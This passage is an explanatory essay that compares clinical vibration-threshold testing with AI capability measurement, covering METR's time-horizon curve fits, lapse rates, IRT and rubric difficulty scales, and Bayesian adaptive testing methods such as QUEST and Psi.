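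*The psychometric function* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001) used simulated observers to show that estimates of both threshold and slope are seriously biased when observers sometimes lapse but the fit assumes they never do. Wichmann and Hill therefore estimated the lapse rate along with the rest of the curve, but restricted it to small values, such as 0 to 6%. The fit can then account for a few careless answers without attributing a real loss of feeling to lapses.

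An invented example shows roughly how large the bias can be. Suppose that a person, when paying attention, feels a vibration of 104 dB on 30% of trials and one of 110 dB on 99%, never reports a vibration that isn't there, and lapses on 4% of trials at any strength. Over very many trials at each level, an examiner will find success rates of about 29% and 95%. A logistic curve (the most common choice for F) without a lapse rate has to pass through both points.

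| | 50% threshold | 80% threshold | Slope per dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's real curve | 104.9 dB | 106.5 dB | 0.91 |
| Curve fitted without a lapse rate | 105.4 dB | 107.6 dB | 0.64 |

The fitted slope is 29% too shallow, and the 80% threshold is 1.1 dB too high. At ISO's rate of normal ageing, that threshold error makes the finger look three or four years older. The error in the 50% threshold is less than half as large, which is one reason to prefer it.

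### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much sooner. Human time takes the place of the decibel scale, but it is less secure than a physical unit.

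Version 1.1 of METR's test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without usable times. Each model attempts each task usually six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

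METR fits a logistic curve to these results, using the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve is equivalent to:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit estimates two parameters for each model, the 50% horizon h and the slope β. When t = h, the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Because some tasks are close variants of one another, METR groups the tasks into 79 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

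METR fits the general curve with both the guess rate and the lapse rate set to zero. The zero guess rate is reasonable, because nobody completes an hour of programming by picking an answer at random, but the zero lapse rate is riskier.

METR calculates the confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data. It draws a new set of task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task, and fits the curve again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Wichmann and Hill also recommend a bootstrap for people's thresholds, but theirs only has to simulate new answers, because bursts at 105 dB are interchangeable. Two tasks that take a person four hours can be very different, so METR's intervals also have to account for variation in the choice of tasks.

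### From the 50% horizon to other rates

To find the horizon at another success rate p, set the curve equal to p. Then (t/h)^β = 1/p − 1, and solving for t gives:

horizon at success rate p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% horizon, 1/p − 1 is 1/4. The table shows the calculation for two models with the same 50% horizon of 4 hours but different slopes.

| Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
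|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 60 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 0.6 | 4 hours | 24 minutes | 7 seconds |

The estimated horizon depends more on the curve's slope at higher success rates. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Lapses are also a problem, because a model that fails 2% of even the easiest tasks has no 99% horizon, however long its 50% horizon is.

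### Lapses in an AI model's curve

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much its results depend on the statistics. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon at the time, just under 12 hours, but it sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. METR changed all of those failures to successes and fitted the curve again. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon to 9 hours. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

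Judging from the published horizons, the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. The steeper curve is higher than the original for tasks shorter than roughly five hours and lower for longer ones. The original 50% horizon was well beyond five hours, so the new one is shorter.

Ignoring lapses made the person in the invented touch test look less sensitive, but it made Opus 4.6 look more capable. The direction of the error depends on where the trials are. The touch examiner tested levels on both sides of the threshold, whereas METR had very few tasks longer than 12 hours. When failures on short tasks flattened METR's curve, there was therefore little data to keep its far end from rising. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose estimate dropped substantially after METR's change.

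Turning every short failure into a success probably overcorrects, since some of the failures may reflect a real inability. METR also tried a milder change, multiplying the curve by 0.995, which is a lapse rate of 0.5%. METR's figures imply that this lowers the horizon only to about 11 hours. But METR took the 0.5% loosely from research on how often people fail trivial tasks, so the small effect doesn't show that lapses matter little. A better test would estimate the rate from the models' own failures, as Wichmann and Hill do for people.

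### The regularization mistake

The same analysis explains an error that METR had corrected on 3 March 2026. The curve-fitting included regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values. Instead of simply maximising the likelihood, the calculation maximised:

10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

The penalty grows with the slope, so it made every curve slightly too shallow. Flattening the curve moves the 50% point towards longer tasks for a strong model, which succeeds on most of the tasks, and towards shorter ones for a weak model, which fails most of them. The error therefore exaggerated the gap between old and new models. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

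Such a mistake could affect any patient's threshold too, but a clinic that runs a simple staircase can check the average of six reversals by hand. Fitting a curve requires more trust in the software.

### Choosing between curves

Statisticians could reasonably choose different curves. METR tried eleven alternatives on the same data, including curves that fall away more slowly at the ends, moving averages, and a single slope shared by all models. For Opus 4.6, the results differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Other models' results generally differed less. Most of the alternatives gave recent models a shorter 50% horizon than the published one.

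To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the results on that family. The shared slope predicted best. Judging from METR's figures, it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours instead of 12. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 models and found that a shared slope predicted better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

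A shared slope probably works better because the data for a single model are too noisy to determine its slope well. But if every model has the same slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, about a fifth on METR's figures, so the 80% horizon adds no information about how models differ. The shared slope is probably the better choice for comparing models' overall ability, but finding out whether new models have become more dependable on short tasks requires separate slopes and enough tasks to estimate them.

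Nguyen and Fithian improved the predictions further by letting the shared curve bend. In METR's curve, each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, but they found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Much of the improvement came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so we can infer little from the bend about the horizons of the newest models.

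### When the threshold nears the end of the range

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the model's results on the many shorter tasks rule out a very short horizon, but few tasks were long enough to rule out a very long one.

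METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of at least 8 hours, up from 14, but METR had human times for only five of them (METR, 2026). None takes longer than 30 hours. At 30 hours, the published curve for Opus 4.6 still predicts a success rate of about 37%, so no task is long enough to test the part of the curve below that rate. A vibrometer test would leave the same gap if a patient still felt the device's weakest vibration on 37% of trials.

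With so few long tasks, a few of them can change the result a lot. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a small group of machine-learning research tasks. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had passed four of these on 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 passed them on 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised these. Opus 4.6 may just be good at this kind of work, which the suite happened to include.

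Errors in the human times can also inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the longest times in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates. METR's attempted correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out any correction from zero to 60%. The published intervals also treat the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%.

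When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1. This is more honest than recording an arbitrary maximum, as some clinics do for patients who feel nothing at full power. But the newest models, which people most want to compare, still have no usable threshold.

The intervals can make two models look harder to tell apart than they are. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours and overlapped a good deal with the one for Opus 4.6. But METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, although both attempted the same tasks. Fitting both models to each resample and recording the ratio of their horizons would cancel some of the error they share, as pairing does for percentage scores.

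### Measuring the same model twice

METR's move to version 1.1 in January 2026 gives some evidence of how repeatable horizon estimates are. METR increased the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The new estimates were generally within the old intervals. The estimate for Opus 4.5 also became more precise, with its upper limit falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

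A second comparison comes closer to a clinical retest. METR had also replaced Vivaria, the software that ran its tests, with Inspect, a program from the UK's AI Security Institute. It measured five models on the old set of tasks with both programs.

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 1.05 |
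| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | 0.93 |

Bland–Altman limits of agreement, calculated on the logarithms of these horizons, run from 45% lower to 59% higher on the second test. If we ignore the average shift between the two programs, a horizon would have to change by a factor of about 1.7 to exceed the error. At the rate METR estimated for the period since 2023, leading models took a little over three months to improve that much.

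Five models are far too few to estimate the limits precisely. Some of the disagreement was also a real effect of the software, since GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with Vivaria. Results may also be more repeatable on the larger suite. When METR ran three models on it with both programs, the horizons were 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. However, none of these models was near the end of the range.

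The growth trend is more stable than the individual horizons in some respects. An error that doubles every model's horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged, and ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis. It changed more when the tasks changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days with the old suite to 131 with version 1.1, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

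### Longer tasks

A test needs harder items once test-takers can pass its hardest ones. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Faisal also cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

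Every task in version 1.1 is shorter than a 40-hour work week, so the old suite could not have located a threshold of that length. But if time horizons double every 3.6 months, doubling the length of the longest tasks keeps the test useful for only another 3.6 months, and making them ten times as long adds about a year. Measuring human times for such tasks is also expensive, because METR typically has about four people attempt each one, which takes 160 hours of skilled work for a 40-hour task and 1,600 for a 400-hour one. As tasks get longer, METR will probably have to rely more on estimated times, which were already less accurate than measured times in version 1.1.

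## What takes the place of vibration strength

A vibration threshold and a time horizon are both positions on a scale of difficulty, so neither can be more trustworthy than its scale. The scale used in touch testing is unusually good. An engineer can measure how strongly a probe vibrates, in metres per second squared, without anyone touching it. The examiner can set almost any strength, and calibration shows whether the machine delivers it. At a given frequency and place on the skin, a stronger vibration is also easier to feel.

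How hard a vibration is to feel depends on its frequency as well as its strength. In the six studies that Brammer and Piercy compared, a vibration of 103.5 dB was above every average threshold at 31.5 Hz and below every one at 125 Hz. A physical unit helps only if researchers use it. Silva and colleagues excluded 30 papers from their review of thresholds in the hand solely because the results lacked usable figures or were reported in units such as volts, or in decibels with no reference level.

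AI researchers have three main substitutes for vibration strength:

| Scale | Unit | What the values depend on | How a tester gets a new level | Link with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration amplitude | m/s² or dB | The probe's movement | Turns a dial | Strong at one frequency and place |
| Human completion time | Minutes | The people timed | Writes a task and times people on it | Strong for software, weak for some other work |
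| IRT difficulty | None | The AI models tested | Writes an item and gives it to many models | Built in |
| Annotated demand level | Steps on a rubric | The rubric and whoever applies it | Writes an item and has it rated | Differs between rubrics |

Some artificial tasks have a setting that controls their difficulty, such as the number of word-replacement rules in Kutomanov's test. But nobody can say how many rules would make that test as hard as a difficult legal question, so a test of varied work needs a more general scale of difficulty.

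### Human completion time

Minutes are a familiar unit, and a task's length in minutes doesn't change when a new AI model comes out. But measuring it relies on people, who vary a lot. METR used tasks that several professionals had completed to estimate that 80% of single attempts take between about a third of and three times the task's true length. For expert estimates, the range was about a quarter to four times.

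If a vibrometer's amplitude were wrong by a factor of three, the error would be 9.5 dB, equivalent to about 30 years of normal ageing in a fingertip. Averaging four successful attempts at a task narrows the range of error in its estimated length from a factor of three to about 1.7. These errors also partly cancel across a suite of 228 tasks, whereas a badly calibrated vibrometer distorts every reading in the same direction.

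Random errors in task length don't cancel completely. When METR added about as much random error as the task lengths already contained, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from unchanged to 2.5 times as long. The same errors tend to make 80% horizons too short, because models fail long tasks mislabelled as short, where the curve predicts almost certain success.

Testers also have to decide whose working times to use and how to account for people who fail. METR describes its eight-hour horizon as closer to eight hours of work by a new hire or an outside contractor than by someone who knows the job well. In one analysis of tasks that involve operating a computer, METR divided the human times by the 72% human success rate, which raised every time by 38%. METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for human times could shift horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

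### Equal ratios of time, unequal steps of difficulty

Even perfect times would not guarantee an evenly spaced scale, because difficulty for AI may not rise steadily with human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how it rises from METR's results for 26 AI systems. Their fullest model has two parts:

log-odds of success = ability of the system − β × difficulty of the task

difficulty of the task = f(log of human time) + family effect + task effect

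The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The two effects let a task, or a family of similar tasks, be harder or easier than expected from its length. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a monotone spline, a smooth curve that can bend or flatten but never fall. All 26 systems share the same f.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. Raising a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

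Errors in the human times could account for some of the flat stretch. If some "5-minute" tasks really take 15 minutes and some "15-minute" tasks take 5, the two groups will look more alike than they are. Nguyen and Fithian assume the times are accurate, so their analysis cannot rule this out. But such errors should flatten the rest of the curve too, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

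Nguyen and Fithian propose two plots for checking such a scale. One, the time-to-difficulty conversion plot, shows each task as a point, with human time on the horizontal axis and estimated difficulty for AI on the vertical axis. They compare the fitted curve with a line whose slope corresponds to human time explaining half of the variation in difficulty. Where the curve is flatter than this line, human time predicts difficulty poorly. On METR's tasks, human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly in the flat stretch of the curve.

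The conditional success plot shows each system's predicted success rate on tasks of fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the system's release date. If task length affects success, the curves for different lengths are far apart, but the curves for 4 and 15 minutes are close together. A system with a 15-minute horizon is therefore only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of any length.

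Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the new horizons from the same model did. METR's chart may therefore represent ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading. The match may not hold once the suite has longer tasks, because difficulty may level off again or rise more steeply somewhere beyond 30 hours.

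### Where length predicts little

Nguyen and Fithian call the general method capability anchoring. A researcher estimates each task's difficulty from AI systems' results, works out how difficulty relates to some outside measure, and reports the value of that measure at which a system has a 50% chance of success. Any outside measure that predicts difficulty could work. Nguyen and Fithian cite the Lexile framework for reading as an earlier use of the idea.

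Several plausible measures of task difficulty predict a model's success poorly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found no significant link between the price of a freelance programming job and whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded at it. Video length was not much better at predicting whether a model could answer questions about a video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. By extrapolation, it would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

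Long videos may contain a lot of irrelevant material, so METR also ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions with notes on how much of the video each one required. Doubling the required length lowered the success rate by 0.9 points, and the data were consistent with no effect. METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning. Extra steps would lower the success rate, since a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a task that needs 100 correct steps in a row only 37% of the time.

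Video length is not the same as human time, since people can skip through a video. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They collected 12,078 examples of text-based work from across the US economy and had five of 41 language models attempt each one. Experienced workers reported how long each example would take a person and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

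In the job families that Mertens and colleagues examined, the models succeeded 60% of the time, and a tenfold increase in task length lowered that by only 6.6 points. In roughly half of the families, the effect of length was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On METR's tasks, the slope fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 implies that the same increase would lower success from 60% to about 27%.

The workers estimated the times rather than measuring them, and errors in those estimates flatten the curve. But to make the slope about a fifth as steep, the variance of the errors would have to be about four times that of the true times. Mixing strong and weak models can also flatten a curve, but the slope stayed shallow when the researchers allowed for differences between models. Much of the gap is therefore probably real. A long report may take a person all day to draft even if no part of it is hard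 for a language model, while a long programming task can fail because of one early mistake. For work like drafting reports, a time horizon would be so sensitive to small errors that a plain success rate is more useful.

### Difficulty estimated from the models' answers

Item response theory (IRT) avoids the need for human times by estimating difficulty from the models' own results. A common version is:

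log-odds of success = a × (ability − difficulty)

Here *a* describes how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The predictions stay the same if a researcher adds 100 to every ability and every difficulty, or doubles them all and halves *a*. The results therefore cannot determine where zero is or how large one unit is. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a scale of this type to adjust AI prices for quality, acknowledges that the scale's origin and unit are arbitrary and needs only the relative positions of models.

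Someone has to fix the scale by convention. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the Epoch Capabilities Index gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so one unit is a twentieth of the gap between two commercial products. A scale can work with an arbitrary unit, as Celsius does with one originally based on the freezing and boiling points of water. The bigger problem is that the other models' scores can change when researchers add more models.

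Imagine a test with two questions, one about an obscure historical date and one requiring a long calculation. Large models that answer immediately might mostly know the date but fail the calculation, while small models trained to reason step by step might mostly get the calculation right but miss the date. Fitting IRT to the first group's results would make the calculation look harder, and fitting it to the second group's would make the date look harder. The example is simplified but realistic, because Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) found in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, while step-by-step reasoning mainly improves abilities such as logic and mathematics.

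If models differed only in overall ability, and the same questions were hard for all of them, the choice of models would matter much less. It would still affect how precisely IRT could estimate the difficulty of the hardest questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind Epoch AI's index, notes that few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so the index probably overestimates those benchmarks' difficulty. The estimates may fall as better models are tested, even if the questions stay the same.

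A touch clinic would have the same trouble if it defined the strength of a vibration by the share of its patients who felt it. The same vibration would count as weak in a diabetes clinic and strong in a university sports centre. The clinic could still rank its own patients, just as IRT can rank models across many benchmarks at once, but it couldn't tell another clinic what vibration to use.

### Levels assigned by a rubric

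Zhou and colleagues tried to determine a question's difficulty by examining the question itself. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, or how unusual the question is, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to answer it.

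Each rubric runs from 0, for questions that don't make that demand at all, to 5 and above, with three sample questions for every level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with numbers. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

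The researchers could then find a threshold for each model on each scale. For knowledge of natural sciences, for example, they used only the questions on which no other demand had a higher level, calculated the success rate at each level, and fitted a curve. Llama 3.1 405B had a 50% success rate at level 4.3 and got 62% of those questions right overall. If someone repeated each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times, the overall percentage would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and so the threshold, would stay the same.

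Thresholds near the top of the scale are less certain. Zhou and colleagues made every curve eventually fall to zero by adding an artificial point at level 20 with no successes and giving it half the total weight in the fit. The battery had few questions hard enough to make the best models fail, so thresholds above 5 depend heavily on this choice. Estimating them this way resembles assigning a threshold of 400 grams to a patient who cannot feel the 300-gram filament.

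The ratings were nevertheless good at predicting success. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a random forest, a statistical method, to predict success from the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the question is to guess. They scored each forest by the probability that it would rank a question the model got right above one the model got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The average score was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of training and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but scored 0.79 on new tasks and fell further behind on new benchmarks.

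This is strong evidence that the levels contain useful information about difficulty, but weaker evidence that they are evenly spaced, because a random forest doesn't need even spacing. It can learn that level 3 is much harder than level 2 on one scale and barely harder on another.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tested the original rule of thumb for the spacing between levels, which was that each extra level should cut the share of the world's population who can answer by a factor of ten. They collected human results from school and reasoning tests, and asked language models to estimate how everyone in the world would have done. The estimated factor was about 32 for volume and 17 for attention, but only about 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. A model with a threshold of 4 on two scales may therefore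 be exceptional by human standards on one and ordinary on the other.

Those factors are rough. Romero and colleagues tested whether language models could estimate a full group's results from a subgroup's. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on one reasoning test but 12 to 16 on an international school test. No comparable check is possible for the whole world. The share of people who can answer a question is a meaningful outside unit, but nobody has yet measured it well enough to calibrate the scales.

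### One threshold or a profile

Setting a single threshold on any of these scales assumes that ability is mostly one thing, and there is good evidence that it is. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), one weighted combination of the benchmarks accounts for 79.4% of the variance in scores among leading models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but took this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

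Other analyses disagree on the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early study of 29 models that found three factors and a later one that found a general factor. The ADeLe Team, the group behind the 18 rubrics, cites an analysis for Epoch AI that found two, and attributes the disagreement to narrow sets of benchmarks and changes in the models tested. These methods cannot detect an ability that every model has or every model lacks, because it creates no differences in scores.

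A share of variance has the same weakness as the ICC, because it depends on how much the subjects differ. Newer AI models tend to be better at nearly everything, so a sample that runs from old to new will produce a large general factor even if models of the same age have different strengths.

Clinicians measure vibration thresholds separately at each frequency and place, because damage may affect only some kinds of receptor. The review by Silva and colleagues included only papers that reported each frequency separately. Averaging across frequencies would hide the losses clinicians look for. If a patient lost 21 dB at one of seven frequencies, the average threshold would rise by only 3 dB. Similarly, a model with a high average score may fail at a job that needs one ability it lacks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) also raises this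 risk.

METR's results already suggest reporting a profile of horizons across different types of task. In 2025, METR estimated that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A buyer who wants an AI system to fill in web forms would learn little from the system's horizon on software tasks.

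A profile is harder to measure for AI than for touch. An examiner can choose a vibration frequency that mainly stimulates one kind of receptor, and the person will feel the vibration if any receptor responds. An AI task usually needs several abilities, and the model may fail if any of them is too weak. For example, a model could fail a chemistry question because it lacks the knowledge, makes an arithmetic error or misreads an instruction. Choosing questions that demand at least as much of one ability as of any other reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

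No one knows of anything in a language model that, like the receptors in skin, would settle how many thresholds to measure. The 18 rubrics come largely from human psychology, and some of their levels rise and fall together. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the rubrics predicted success about as well as all 18. Each threshold also needs enough questions of the right difficulty, and Zhou and colleagues had only about 300 questions for understanding other minds. With a limited budget, measuring six thresholds well would probably be more useful than measuring 18 roughly.

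## Choosing the next test item by calculation

Once a tester knows how difficult each item is, a computer can use all the answers so far to calculate which one to present next. Researchers developed such procedures separately for sensory thresholds and for school exams, where they call the method computerised adaptive testing. Both kinds follow the same loop:

1. Start with an estimate of the subject's ability and of how uncertain it is.
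2. Present the item that should reduce the uncertainty most.
3. Update the estimate with the answer.
4. Repeat until the estimate is precise enough or the trials run out.

### QUEST

In 1983, Watson and Pelli published QUEST, one of the most popular of these procedures for measuring thresholds. It starts with a probability for each threshold the person might have, based on earlier measurements of other people. Each answer then changes those probabilities according to Bayes' theorem, as King-Smith (1994) explains in *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*. The computer multiplies the probability of each threshold by the chance that someone with that threshold would have given that answer.

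In this invented example, the examiner considers only five thresholds. The examiner gives the first burst at 105 dB, the most probable threshold, and the person feels it.

| Possible threshold | Probability before | Chance of "yes" at 105 dB | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 dB | 10% | 90% | 9% | 18% |
| 103 dB | 20% | 75% | 15% | 30% |
| 105 dB | 40% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
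| 107 dB | 20% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| 109 dB | 10% | 10% | 1% | 2% |

The products add up to 50%, so dividing each by 50% gives the last column, which is the starting point for the next trial. A threshold of 109 dB is still possible but now very unlikely.

QUEST presents the next burst at the most probable threshold, which here is 105 dB again. That ignores much of the information in the answer, because a threshold below 105 dB is now four times as likely as one above it. The average of the distribution has moved to 104 dB. King-Smith simulated tests of up to 20 trials and found that presenting the average, a version known as ZEST, gave more precise thresholds than presenting the most probable value. The QUEST software in Psychtoolbox offers both rules, so a laboratory that reports only that it used QUEST hasn't fully described its procedure.

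The examiner can stop when the variance of the distribution falls below a chosen limit. Results then have about the same precision for every patient, though the number of trials can differ.

QUEST needs more assumptions than a staircase. It assumes the threshold stays constant during the test, so if a patient tires halfway through, the estimate will fall somewhere between their fresh and tired thresholds. It also assumes a fixed slope for the success curve. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* warns that a wrong slope can bias the threshold, though measuring each person's slope takes many more trials.

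The starting probabilities matter too, especially in a short test. King-Smith based them on 18,944 visual thresholds from patients and people with normal sight, and found that very high thresholds were much more common than very low ones. A clinic that based its starting probabilities only on healthy volunteers would begin by assuming that severe nerve damage is almost impossible, and would need extra trials to detect it.

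### Psi and its variants

Psi, which Kontsevich and Tyler published in 1999, estimates the slope along with the threshold. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when many values are about equally probable and low when one value is nearly certain:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

*A flexible Bayesian method for adaptive measurement in psychophysics* (Barthelmé and Mamassian, 2008) describes how the computer chooses a trial. For every strength it could present, it calculates the entropy that would remain after a "yes" and after a "no". It averages the two, weighted by how likely each answer is, and presents the strength with the lowest average. The calculation covers only the next trial, because planning all the remaining trials would take too much computation.

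In the example with five thresholds, entropy starts at 1.47. A burst at 105 dB would lower it to 1.34 on average, and one at 113 dB would lower it only to 1.46, so the reduction at 105 dB is about nine times as large. A "no" at 113 dB would be very informative, but the chance of getting one is only 2%.

Psi can use trials to measure the slope when a clinic only wants the threshold. A variant called psi-marginal avoids this. According to Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method*, the researcher can mark any parameter of the curve as a nuisance. The procedure then measures that parameter only as far as doing so helps measure the others. Another variant, psi-grid, narrows the range of values it covers as the test goes on.

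In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) compared these procedures on simulated people taking a depth vision test of 60 to 120 trials. When success rose steadily with the strength of the stimulus, psi-marginal did about as well with 60 trials as Psi did with 120. All the adaptive methods were clearly better than the method of constant stimuli, but that method was at somewhat of a disadvantage because its levels covered a very wide range and few were near any one person's threshold.

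Some people's depth vision gets worse again when the stimulus becomes very strong. Methods that assumed performance always rises with stimulus strength had typical errors of more than 4,000% on these people. Chopin and colleagues therefore also tested versions that allowed performance to fall. These versions measured the same people well, but some no longer reliably detected random answering. Psi and psi-grid gave more than 21% of random responders a measurable threshold, even with 120 trials. Psi-marginal did so for about 4% with 60 trials and 0.15% with 120.

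The versions that assumed a rising curve all missed fewer than 1.1% of random responders. The likely reason is that random responders cannot keep succeeding on strong stimuli, as a rising curve requires. If the curve is allowed to fall, their failures can look like the normal decline. A more flexible curve can therefore make a test worse at detecting a meaningless result, so a clinic should allow for a decline only if its patients might really show one.

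### How much one item reveals

Computerised adaptive tests usually measure how much an item reveals by its Fisher information. In the two-parameter IRT model, it depends on the subject's probability of success, p, and on *a*, the item's discrimination between strong and weak subjects:

information = a²p(1 − p)

standard error of the ability = 1/√(total information from all items)

The standard error is in logits, the units of the log-odds scale. An item with a = 1 and a 50% chance of success has an information of 0.25. Twenty such items give a total information of 5 and a standard error of 1/√5, or 0.45 logits. The table shows how many items of other kinds would give the same precision.

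| Chance of success | Discrimination | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.16 | about 31 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.0475 | about 105 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.0099 | about 505 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.00 | 5 |

Items that a model almost always fails are as uninformative as those it almost always passes. Guessing also reduces an item's information. If a model would answer a four-option multiple-choice question correctly half the time without guessing, guessing raises its success rate to 62.5% and lowers the item's information from 0.25 to 0.15.

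A standard error of 0.45 logits is still large. Its 95% interval runs from models that would pass 29% of these items to models that would pass 71%. Because precision grows with the square root of the information, a standard error of 0.1 would take 400 items with a = 1, even if every item's difficulty exactly matched the model's ability.

### Why a staircase needs a dial

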